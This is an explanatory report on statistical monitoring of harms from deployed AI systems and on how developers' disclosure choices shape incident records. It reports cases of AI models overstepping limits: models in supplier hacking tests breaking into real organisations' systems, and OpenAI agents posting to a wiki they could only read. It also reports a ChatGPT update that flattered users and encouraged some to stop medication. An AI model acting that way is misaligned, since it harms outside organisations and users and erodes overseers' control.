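A threshold of 4.6, or ln(100), guarantees an average of at least 100 weeks before a false alarm. Five reports within three weeks would bring the score to that threshold. If harm quadrupled and people reported it immediately, the score would rise by about 0.64 a week and reach the threshold in roughly seven weeks. Because of the reset, a long quiet period beforehand doesn't delay the alarm.

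### The test used for vaccines

A CUSUM needs the developer to choose an increase to look for. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which US researchers developed for vaccine surveillance, uses whatever increase fits the data best. If c is the number of events so far and μ is now the number expected so far, the score is

c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ)

when c is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. The analyst signals a problem as soon as the score passes a critical value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the analyst must calculate this value before monitoring starts, from the statistical model, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look.

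For a year of monitoring the assistant, with 13 expected reports and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the critical value is about 3.5. The score would exceed this with 7 reports in the first 8 weeks or 15 in the first 26. But the score covers the whole period since monitoring began, so quiet early weeks make a later problem harder to detect. If 6 reports arrived in the first 26 weeks and 8 more in the next 8 weeks, the score would be only about 1.5, although the 8-week window would have triggered an alarm.

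In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied MaxSPRT to vaccination records and insurance claims covering more than 43 million people. They reconstructed what an analyst would have seen at the end of each month. The test would have signalled for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, on 30 September 2021 among people aged 18–39 who had received mRNA vaccines. For first doses, the signal was based on 11 cases, about seven times the expected number. The Korean authorities didn't announce a causal link until March 2022.

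The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Jeong and colleagues already knew which conditions to examine. Foreign reports of myocarditis may also have prompted Korean doctors to diagnose more of it. But the method produced no signals for heart attack or for colonic diverticulitis, a comparison condition unrelated to vaccination.

A monitor can require a minimum number of cases, such as 2, before it raises an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, found that a minimum like this can make a test both more powerful and faster at the same overall false-alarm rate. A single early event can no longer cause a false alarm, so the test can use a lower threshold for later events without raising that rate.

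### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

A developer often doesn't know in advance how long it will monitor a system or how often it will check the data. Some tests keep their false-alarm guarantee anyway. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If that claim is true, the bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play (Ville's inequality).

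For the assistant, the developer could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 4 for every report and by 0.47 (e^(−0.75)) for every week that passes, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the reporting rate is still 0.25 a week, the score's expected value stays at 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This score uses the same evidence as the CUSUM but never resets.

| Test | What the developer must choose or know in advance | What it limits | Reports needed in the first 8 weeks | Reports needed in the first 26 weeks |
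|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-week window | Baseline, window, threshold | False alarms per check | 6 | 6 in any 8 weeks |
| CUSUM | Baseline, increase to look for, threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Depends on how closely they cluster | Depends on how closely they cluster |
| MaxSPRT | Baseline, schedule of looks, end of monitoring | False alarms over the planned period | 7 | 15 |
| Betting test | Baseline, how to bet | False alarms at any time | 7 | 17 |

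All four need a correct baseline, which is the hardest thing on the list to get. If publicity doubled the share of harms that people report, the 8-week window would have a 21% chance of raising an alarm at each check, even if the assistant hadn't changed. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested vaccine monitoring on outcomes that the vaccines don't cause, and between 20% and 100% of those outcomes set off an alarm.

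Changes in record-keeping can even reverse a comparison. When researchers first tried out the main US vaccine monitoring system, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a strong trend in recorded seizures, which probably arose because data collection had improved.

Sequential tests also assume that old counts don't change. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, simulated a Poisson test in which up to three events later turned out to be mistakes. The false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 17%. A stricter threshold, designed to tolerate three mistakes, brought the rate back to about 5%, but when there were no mistakes it lengthened the average wait for a true signal by nearly half. Three duplicate or fabricated reports would be a large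 share of the assistant's total, so its developer should verify reports before counting them.

### What delay does to an alarm

Suppose an update quadruples the assistant's harm rate, to 10 harms a week. If people reported immediately, the 8-week window would contain 8 reports on average, and the alarm would have an 81% chance of sounding. With a mean delay of 20 weeks, only about 3 reports arrive in the first 8 weeks, including those about harms from before the update, so the chance of an alarm falls to about 9%.

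A single check doesn't reach a 50% chance of raising an alarm until about 23 weeks after the update. By then the assistant has caused about 230 harms, roughly 170 more than usual. A CUSUM does no better at first, because its score starts to rise on average only when reports exceed 0.54 a week, which takes about ten weeks.

The developer can recover some of the lost statistical power by recording which version of the assistant caused each harm. In the first 8 weeks, the new version would average 0.35 reports if it were as safe as the old one, and 1.4 if it were four times as harmful. An alarm set at 3 or more reports about the new version would have a 17% chance of catching the fourfold increase and a 0.6% chance of a false alarm. A 17% chance is still poor, but it is almost twice the 9% chance from the count that mixes both versions.

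Jeong and colleagues made a similar correction when they multiplied the expected number of cases by the share that insurers would have recorded by then. New York City's health department instead repeats its analysis of the same four weeks as more cases arrive, according to *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City*. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 vaccine monitoring systems and found both approaches, waiting and adjusting. Neither approach gives the analyst any information from reports that people haven't yet sent.

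Vaccines are also an easy case for this kind of rapid monitoring. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review, found no studies that had used it for other medicines. The review suggests that it suits reactions that appear soon after a single dose better than kidney damage or cancer that appears years later. The harm from a chatbot's bad financial advice is more like these delayed harms.

### Alarms that need no outcomes

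Some monitors avoid the delay by watching the system's inputs and outputs instead of waiting to learn whether the outputs were right. They may compare this month's inputs with the training data, or look for a fall in the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, so a monitor can estimate its error rate from its average confidence. If average confidence falls from 98% to 95%, the estimated error rate rises from 2% to 5%.

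These signals can miss a failure. If doctors lower the recommended dose of a drug, users will ask the same questions and the assistant may answer them as confidently as before, but its answers will now be dangerous. A signal can also appear when nothing is wrong. The 2025 review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* notes that shifts in data don't always affect performance.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these alarms on data where the model's accuracy was known to have fallen. Every alarm was set to a false alarm rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that differ subtly from the training images, five tests for shifts detected the failure in only 4–12% of trials with 50 images, about as often as an alarm that sounded at random 10% of the time.

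Tests that compare several models did much better on the same photographs. Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, samples many slight variations of a model and measures how often these variants disagree with the model's usual answer. It first records the highest disagreement on familiar data, then raises an alarm if disagreement on new data is unusually high. D3M caught the failure in 74% of trials. Detectron, an older disagreement test, caught it in 83%, and a standard ensemble of models caught it in 68%.

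The tests ranked differently on other data. On tissue slides from other hospitals, where the images vary with staining and equipment, two of the shift tests that had failed on the photographs succeeded in 87% and 89% of trials. On heart disease records, a third shift test succeeded in 98%, while D3M averaged 69% and varied widely between runs. D3M's main advantage was producing few false alarms on hospital records from after 2018, when the patients had changed but the model's accuracy had barely fallen.

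A developer can use a similar approach for AI agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines a monitor that learns only from successful runs that the developer trusts. The monitor measures how unusual each new run is, and sets its threshold so that only a chosen share of the trusted runs would exceed it. The developer can therefore choose the false-alarm rate without examples of failure, but the detection rate remains unknown. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the assistant's 50,000 weekly cases would produce about 2,500 false flags, compared with 2.5 harms.

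Most of these methods can't detect changes in rare harms. When the assistant's harm rate quadruples from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, its error rate rises by only 0.015 percentage points. At the higher rate, a sample of 50 cases would have a 1% chance of containing a harm. Outcome-free alarms are therefore best used to decide which cases people should read, and the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence that rare harms haven't increased.

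### Tests built on users' complaints

Complaints can reveal which users a system harms most, even if nobody knows how many harms go unreported. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a sequential test that compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users:

1. List the groups in advance and find out what share of users each one makes up.
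2. Choose a factor β, such as 1.5, by which a group must be overrepresented to matter.
3. Keep a betting score for each group. Raise it when a complaint comes from that group and lower it when one comes from anyone else.
4. Flag a group when its score reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

With 10 groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 100. Suppose one group makes up 10% of users but sends half of all reports. In a simple version of the test with β = 1.5 and a fixed bet, each report from that group multiplies the score by 1.85, and every other report multiplies it by 0.85. The score would reach 100 after about 20 reports, which would take about 80 weeks at the running example's rate of 0.25 reports a week.

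Alarms come much sooner when complaints are more frequent. Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. In the replay, they assumed that somebody had already thought to look for myocarditis.

The test shows only that a group files more than its share of reports. To infer that the group is also harmed more, the analyst has to set an upper bound on how much more readily it reports harm. If the group is overrepresented among reports by a factor of β, and its reports per harm are at most b times the average, then its risk of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is at most 1.25, the group has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

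In the earlier example, fluent English speakers reported 18% of errors and an equally large group of other users reported 2%, so fluent speakers would send 90% of the complaints. A test with β = 1.5 would eventually flag them as the victims, although both groups suffered equally.

Dai and colleagues met a version of this problem when they simulated complaints about 183,000 refused mortgage applications. In one simulation, financially weaker applicants complained more often, although the harm being monitored was the refusal of financially healthy applicants. With β = 1.6, the fastest test flagged groups whose average risk was only 1.05 times that of the whole population. Stricter settings could make the tests extremely slow. With β = 1.8 and more favourable reporting, one test did not flag any group within 40,000 complaints in any of 100 trials.

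A comparison between groups also can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. For that, the developer still needs a baseline rate of complaints.

### How long to wait before a wider release

Developers often release a system to a limited group first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, they need an effective exposure of about 60,000 cases without a report to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. At 50,000 cases a week, reaching that exposure takes just over a week if people report every harm immediately. In the running example, it takes about 27 weeks.

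| Situation | Weeks without a report needed to rule out 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Complete and immediate reporting | 1.2 |
| Running example (10% reported, mean delay 20 weeks) | 27 |
| Running example with a tenth of the users | 140 |
| Running example with twice the users | 18 |
| Running example with 50% reported | 11 |
| Running example with a mean delay of 5 weeks | 17 |

A small first stage exposes fewer people to harm, but it takes much longer before an absence of reports is informative. Doubling the users doesn't halve the wait, because the newest cases still need time to produce reports. Vaccine monitoring has the same difficulty. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that monitors became sensitive enough within one or two months for vaccines with quick uptake, but took up to nine months for those with slow uptake. Rarer reactions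 also take longer to detect. In the simulations of *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, monitors most often detected an increase in fever-related seizures after two months. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, they took six months and missed the increase in 10% of runs.

Acceptably safe systems can also fail a requirement of no reports. An assistant that caused harm in 1 case in 40,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of going the 27 weeks without a report. The developer could allow one report instead, but would then have to wait about 36 weeks for the same confidence.

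It has to choose between these rules before release. If it starts with the zero-report rule and switches to the other rule after receiving one report, an assistant with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 20,000 would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further switch of this kind would add to that chance.

### Choosing the alarm before release

A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't suit every harm. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an update has quadrupled the harm rate, and then 6 reports arrive in the first 8 weeks. With the example's delays, the probability rises to about 19%. Rolling back the update is worthwhile if leaving a bad version in place would be more than about 4.3 times as bad as an unnecessary rollback.

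For a chatbot's personality update, that condition is easy to meet. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Users complained loudly online, and OpenAI restored the old version after about a week. Waiting for statistical proof would have been a mistake, because the harm was serious and the update was easy to reverse. But the complaints got a response because the problem was widespread and easy to share, and subtler harms may never attract such attention.

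Withdrawing a triage tool that a hospital relies on could endanger patients, so the hospital should want stronger evidence before withdrawing it. Weaker evidence can still justify a less disruptive response, such as auditing a sample of recent cases. In the running example, an alarm at 4 reports would be false nearly twice a year, but it would have a 37% chance, instead of 9%, of sounding within 8 weeks of a quadrupling. A developer could audit at 4 reports and roll back at 6. If a harm is catastrophic and irreversible, one verified report should be enough to stop the system, and the developer shouldn't rely on reports to find the first case.

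Dai, Raji and colleagues recommend tying specific patterns of complaints to specific actions. Developers should do the same for periods without complaints. Before releasing the assistant, the developer could commit to expanding access only after 27 weeks with at least 50,000 cases a week and no verified reports. An audit would also have to show that people report at least 10% of harms, with an average delay of no more than 20 weeks, and the developer would have to send regular test complaints to check that the reporting system works. If usage fell short, the wait would get longer. If the audit never took place or the test complaints were lost, 27 weeks without verified reports would not count as reassurance.

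## What happens to the record when the developer keeps it?

A rule that expands access after 27 weeks without a verified report works only if somebody finds, verifies and counts the reports. Usually the developer does this, and it stands to lose money if the count goes up. It can record fewer reports, and record them later, without falsifying anything or making the system safer.

### Five choices that change the count

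The developer controls how hard it looks for harms, what it calls an incident, when it starts counting the reporting delay, whom it tells, and whether it releases the exposure figures. These choices affect the reporting probability π, the reporting delay, or what outsiders can do with the count, but not the harm rate λ.

In the running example, the assistant causes about 50 harms by week 20, and the public can expect 1.84 reports. The table changes one choice at a time:

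| Choice | Example | What changes | Expected public reports at week 20 | Chance of an empty public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original example | Nothing | 1.84 | 16% |
| How hard to look | Staff read only half of the complaints | π falls from 10% to 5% | 0.92 | 40% |
| What to call an incident | Only complaints of physical injury count, a fifth of the total | π falls from 10% to 2% | 0.37 | 69% |
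| When to start the clock | Staff investigate each complaint for 10 weeks before recording it | Mean delay rises from 20 to 30 weeks | 0.53 | 59% |
| Whom to tell | The developer tells only a regulator | π falls to zero for the public | 0 | 100% |
| Whether to release exposure | The developer keeps the number of cases secret | Neither π nor the delay | 1.84 | 16% |

A developer that read half of the complaints, counted only injuries and investigated for 10 weeks would log an average of 0.05 reports. Its log would therefore have a 95% chance of being empty, even though the assistant had harmed about 50 people.

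Dating incidents later than the harm also hides the delay. If the developer dates each incident from the day its staff finish investigating, it can truthfully claim to publish every incident within a day, even though the public waits an average of 30 weeks from the harm. Keeping the exposure figures secret doesn't change the incident count, but makes it useless for comparison.

Developers have good reasons for some of these choices. A developer that publishes unchecked complaints will publish duplicates and hoaxes, and a few of those can trigger a false alarm. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer is delaying publication to check the complaints or because the delay suits it.

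### Should outsiders treat silence as bad news?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies can't gain by hiding bad news, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose four developers know that their assistants caused 0, 10, 20 and 30 harms last year. Customers know the four figures but not which developer has which. If all four stay silent, customers assume that each caused the average, 15. The developers with 0 and 10 harms would look better if they published, so they do. Customers now assume that a silent developer caused 25 harms on average, so the developer with 20 publishes too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, so customers can infer its figure.

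This argument needs customers to be sure that every developer knows its own figure. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose a developer is equally likely to have caused 0, 10, 20 or 30 harms, and half of all developers have never searched their logs and don't know their figure. A developer can't prove that it doesn't know. Those that know of 0 or 10 harms still publish, but those that know of 20 or 30 can now hide among the ignorant. Customers who work all this out will assume that a silent developer has caused

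(0.5 × 15 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.125 × 30) ÷ 0.75 = 18.3 harms

where 0.5 is the share of developers that don't know, and 0.125 is the share that know of each of the two bad figures. A developer that knows of 20 harms does better by saying nothing, and one that knows of 30 does much better. Silence is still mildly bad news, but it no longer identifies the worst developers.

Dye's version fits AI better than the original, because developers' logs are huge and many harms don't appear in them. It also suggests a problem with laws that require developers to report only the harms they know about. If every developer that searches must publish the result, customers know that a silent developer hasn't searched, so they assume the average of 15. A developer that searches will also publish 15 on average, so it gains nothing by searching, and it has to pay for the search and perhaps for lawsuits over what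 it finds. Laws that require developers to report harms therefore need to require them to search for harms too.

### When does reporting pay?

A developer that finds a harm nobody else knows about has to weigh the cost of reporting it against the risk of being caught. Suppose reporting costs $1 million in legal fees and lost business, and exposure by someone else costs $10 million. If q is the chance of exposure, silence costs q × $10 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting whenever q is below 10%.

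In the running example, users eventually report 10% of harms. If user reports were the only way a harm could become public, the developer would be exactly at the break-even point, and any doubt about whether people would believe the user would lead it to stay silent.

Some harms are much more likely than others to become public without the developer's help. A robotaxi that hits someone on a busy street will probably be on the news whatever its operator does, so it is in the operator's interest to report it. Hardly anyone would discover that a chatbot gave one user bad financial advice. Developers that follow their interests will therefore report the harms that outsiders would have found anyway, and those reports add the least to what the public knows.

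Hiding many harms is riskier than hiding one. If the developer hides five harms, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 41%. If any exposure leads to an investigation that uncovers the rest, hiding all five costs $20.5 million on average, compared with $5 million for reporting them. This should deter a developer that expects thorough investigations, but not one that expects each complaint to be handled separately.

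In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a regulator could encourage self-reporting by charging self-reporters slightly less than they could expect to pay by staying silent. If the fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 4%, the expected fine is $400,000, so a $390,000 fine for self-reporters makes reporting cheaper. Causing the harm still costs almost as much, so the discount barely weakens the incentive to prevent it, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating people who have already confessed.

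This solution assumes that the regulator controls the whole punishment, but customers, journalists and courts also punish a company that reports a harm. If their reactions cost the company $1 million and silence costs it only $400,000 on average, it won't report even if the regulator waives the fine.

### One testing fault, four announcements

In 2026 a fault at one supplier affected four AI companies at about the same time, which makes their choices unusually easy to compare. The supplier, Irregular, tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers. Some of its tests were meant to be simulations but had access to the real internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems.

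| Company | When and how it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By 24 July, from a search of its own logs | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | By 7 August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it |

The date of OpenAI's notice comes from its own post, OpenAI (2026). Information on the other notices comes from The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In that article, Irregular confirmed that all the breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the affected developers in late July. Google's breaches had happened in May, so the public heard about them at least 110 days later. Google apparently didn't know about them for roughly the first 60 of those days.

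Google told the authorities and the three affected organisations about the hacks but, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), felt they did not require public disclosure. Three companies treated the fault as something to publish within about a week and Google did not, although all four had much the same facts.

While Google stayed silent, outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a company that the fault hadn't affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular in early August whether other clients were affected, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The account explains that Irregular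 had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". A reader would reasonably have concluded that the list of three companies was complete, but five weeks later Google confirmed that it had been affected too.

The number of incidents at the four companies also depends on how an incident is defined. Irregular treats the later disclosures as one underlying issue, not as materially separate incidents. Counting by company gives four, while adding up the companies' own counts gives eight: three for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's three incidents involved six test runs, so a count by run would be higher still.

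Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single faulty test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four companies losing control of four models would be evidence about what the models can do. That is right about the cause, but anyone measuring how often AI systems caused harm should count each break-in separately, even when several share a cause.

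Nobody outside Irregular can calculate an incident rate for its tests either. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't say how many simulations it ran. If it ran 100,000, there were fewer than 10 incidents, but if it ran 10 million, there could have been hundreds. Anthropic published both the incident count and the total for its own search.

One company's disclosure seems to have helped others discover their own incidents. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed a separate break-in at the software platform Hugging Face. Irregular says it acted after working on the issue with a customer, and the dates suggest that customer was Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's search also led to OpenAI, Meta and Google learning about their own incidents. None of the four companies seems to have noticed the break-ins when they happened.

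### Australia and the German wiki

OpenAI was slower with two other incidents. After the Medicare breach, it took 83 days to tell the victim, the Australian government. It spent at most 54 of those days finding the breach and at least 29 deciding to tell the government. Better monitoring could shorten only the first period.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent its warning to a general public inbox, and that it later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. The government then knew for up to two weeks before the public did.

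In the second case, outsiders published first. OpenAI's agents had been posting thousands of messages on a little-used German wiki for programmers, which they had permission to read but not to edit. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) gives most of the dates:

- On 2 June, a moderator of the wiki noticed the posts and deleted them.
- On 21 June, someone visited the wiki from 13 internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The posts fell sharply the next day.
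- In late August, two outside researchers found the posts while looking for signs of unauthorised AI activity, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.
- On 4 September, the researchers published their report through Nightingale, a non-profit that works on AI safety.
- On 5 September, OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident.

The researchers took the 21 June visits as a sign that OpenAI had found out. If they were right, OpenAI had known for 75 days when the report appeared. The visits are only circumstantial evidence, but Outlook Business, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, likewise describes weeks of silence. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said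 it couldn't respond properly to a report it hadn't been allowed to read.

OpenAI added in its public acknowledgement that the industry has no clear standard for what to report about unexpected behaviour, or when and how to report it. This is a fair point, and it means that each company currently sets its own standard. The European Commission did receive an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times on 7 September, but the newspaper did not say when it arrived.

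Most of these incidents happened in tests, so they can't show how often deployed products cause harm. They are also a poor sample of how companies behave, because they exclude any case that a company has successfully hidden. The same companies have sometimes been much more open than the law clearly required. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a long technical report and let METR investigate. Anthropic also published a detailed report on its own incidents.

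### What companies tell their investors

US securities filings provide a much larger sample. Listed companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) points out that false or incomplete filings can lead to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), private lawsuits or criminal charges. If the threat of legal action were enough to make companies record AI harms, those harms should appear in these filings.

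In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident. The filings specifically described only 4 incidents (1.3%). Another 3 appeared only through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit. For 278 incidents, the filings discussed only a related technology or kind of harm in general terms, and for 22 they contained nothing relevant. The researchers then read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing the search had missed.

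In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied a more lenient test to 1,901 incidents from three databases. They sorted incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had mentioned the incident's type of risk either before or after the incident. For half of the incidents, it had not.

The first study found no substantive disclosure for 97.7% of incidents, and the second found no matching risk for 50%. These results are compatible because only the second study counts a general warning that a chatbot may give false information as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported 33 incidents themselves, or 1.7%, which is close to the first study's 1.3%.

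General warnings are weak evidence of whether harm has occurred, because companies publish them either way. By Bayes' rule, a sentence that is equally likely with or without an incident doesn't change the odds that there was one. In 845 cases, the company had mentioned the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the text unchanged in 45% of them and made changes that added nothing about the risk in another 44%.

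Companies are getting better at warning about risks. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk the company had never mentioned, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But coverage depends heavily on who is harmed. Filings covered 67% of system failures and only 2% of broad social harms, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings once it threatens to cost them money. The few incidents with substantive disclosures in the first study fit this explanation, since most involved formal legal action or large sums, such as $304 million at the property company Zillow.

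Neither study shows that companies broke the law or concealed anything they had to disclose. One harmful conversation is unlikely to matter to an investor in a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. But an analyst who used filings as an incident log would miss almost every harm. If journalists cover 10% of harms and companies describe 1.3% of those in their filings, the filings contain about 1 harm in 770. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in either study because they are private, although Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

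### Late reports from device and car makers

Companies in other industries have had to report harms for decades, and some of the reports still arrive late. US makers of medical devices generally must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022. The FDA received 71% of them within 30 days, but 9% took more than six months. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports.

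An analyst who applied the industry's average delay to every manufacturer when nowcasting would underestimate how many harms the three slowest had yet to report, so those companies would look safer than they were. Analysts should estimate the delay separately for each company that has enough reports.

Carmakers have even less time to report serious crashes that involve driver-assistance or self-driving systems. In August 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That may well be true, but the record was incomplete until the reports arrived, just as it would have been if Tesla had held them back.

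Tesla looks much better in the securities study. It had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. A company can therefore be very open with investors about possible risks and still be late in reporting actual incidents to a regulator.

A prompt report can also leave out the worst part of an incident. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first reports on the October 2023 crash hadn't mentioned that its robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. In the filings that Chincholikar and Chawla examined, General Motors, Cruise's owner, reported a financial impact of about $478 million, hundreds of times the penalty. That figure doesn't separate the cost of the crash from the cost of the incomplete reports, so a developer can't use it to work out how much complete reports would have saved.

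### Why the most careful developer can look the most dangerous

Developers that search hardest for harms find the most, so they can look worse than competitors that didn't search. Suppose two developers each have an assistant that has caused 50 harms by week 20. The first searches its logs, finds 40 of the harms and publishes them all. The second waits for complaints and publishes the harms reported to it, an average of 1.84. Judging by the published counts, the first assistant seems about 22 times as dangerous.

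The comparison becomes fair if both developers also publish how they looked for harms. The first can show from tests that its search finds 80% of harms, so its estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The second has a π of 10%, and 37% of its eventual reports have arrived, so its estimated total is 1.84 ÷ (0.10 × 0.37), which is also 50. The second estimate is far less certain because it rests on only one or two reports. The first developer should also get credit for having the more certain estimate.

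NHTSA gives a similar warning about its crash data. Some carmakers receive crash data automatically from their vehicles, while others rely mostly on customer reports. The first group will report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous. Similarly, Anthropic had three incidents with Irregular and Meta had one, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models were more dangerous. Anthropic published the size of its search, but the accounts of Meta's case don't give the extent of Meta's search.

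If customers, journalists and regulators judge a developer by the number of harms it finds, without considering how thoroughly it searched, they penalise the searching they want to encourage. If a search finds 40 harms and each one leads to a bad headline, the developer's managers may not pay for another search.

### Which remedies would change the record?

Protecting companies that report lowers the cost of reporting. In the earlier case, if protection cut that cost from $1 million to $500,000, a company would save money on average by staying silent only if the chance of exposure was below 5%, instead of 10%. Aviation has a well-known system of this kind. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and doesn't punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from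 other safety-critical fields in which confidential or non-punitive channels strongly affected how many incidents were recorded.

That strength also makes measurement harder, because when a new protection raises π by an unknown amount, report counts from before and after the change are no longer comparable. Confidential reports are best used for learning how things go wrong. Full immunity would go too far for serious harms, because a company that could avoid any penalty by confessing would have less reason to prevent them. The reduced fine that Kaplow and Shavell propose avoids most of this problem.

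By contrast, protecting employees who speak to outsiders raises q, the chance of exposure. If a colleague might report a hidden harm, managers can no longer assume that q is only 2% or 3%. Such protection is probably the cheapest way to uncover harms that appear only in a company's internal records.

An outside audit can check how hard a company looked and what it left out, as long as the auditor chooses which records to examine. Preparing for an audit can also uncover incidents, as when Anthropic found its fourth while gathering files for METR. But an auditor that depends on its clients for money may leave disclosure to them. Irregular, which wasn't hired as an auditor, knew about all four companies' incidents and timed its own account around its customers' announcements.

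The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests companies' models, handled a similar problem faster. Its security monitoring detected unusual activity in a test on 28 July, and AISI stopped the test within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond their limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI's post the next day links to AISI's public account. AISI didn't need to keep the companies as customers, which may have made it easier to be open, though two cases don't prove that public bodies are more open than private ones.

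Random inspection raises the chance of exposure for every harm, including those that no user would notice. Suppose a hidden harm has a 4% chance of coming out on its own. If an inspector also examines a share s of all cases at random and recognises every harm in them, the total chance is

1 − 0.96 × (1 − s)

This reaches the 10% break-even point when s is 6.25%. For the assistant in the running example, the inspector would have to check about 3,100 cases a week, or about 6,200 if the inspector recognises only half of the harms. This is too many for people to read, though an inspector could use software to find the suspicious ones. Alternatively, the inspector could pick 1 developer in 16 at random each year and search its logs thoroughly. Random inspections also provide a direct estimate of π.

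Several groups want a separate body to keep the record. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national AI incident database in the US, similar to those for aviation incidents and medical-device failures. Such a database could set one definition of an incident and one starting date for measuring delays. But if it relied on companies for reports, its contents would still depend on how hard they looked for incidents and how long they waited to report them. The FDA keeps its own database, and manufacturers still send it reports more than six months late. The new body should therefore also accept reports from users, hospitals, employees and affected organisations. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, knew about the unwanted posts three months before the public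 did and could have reported them to such a body.

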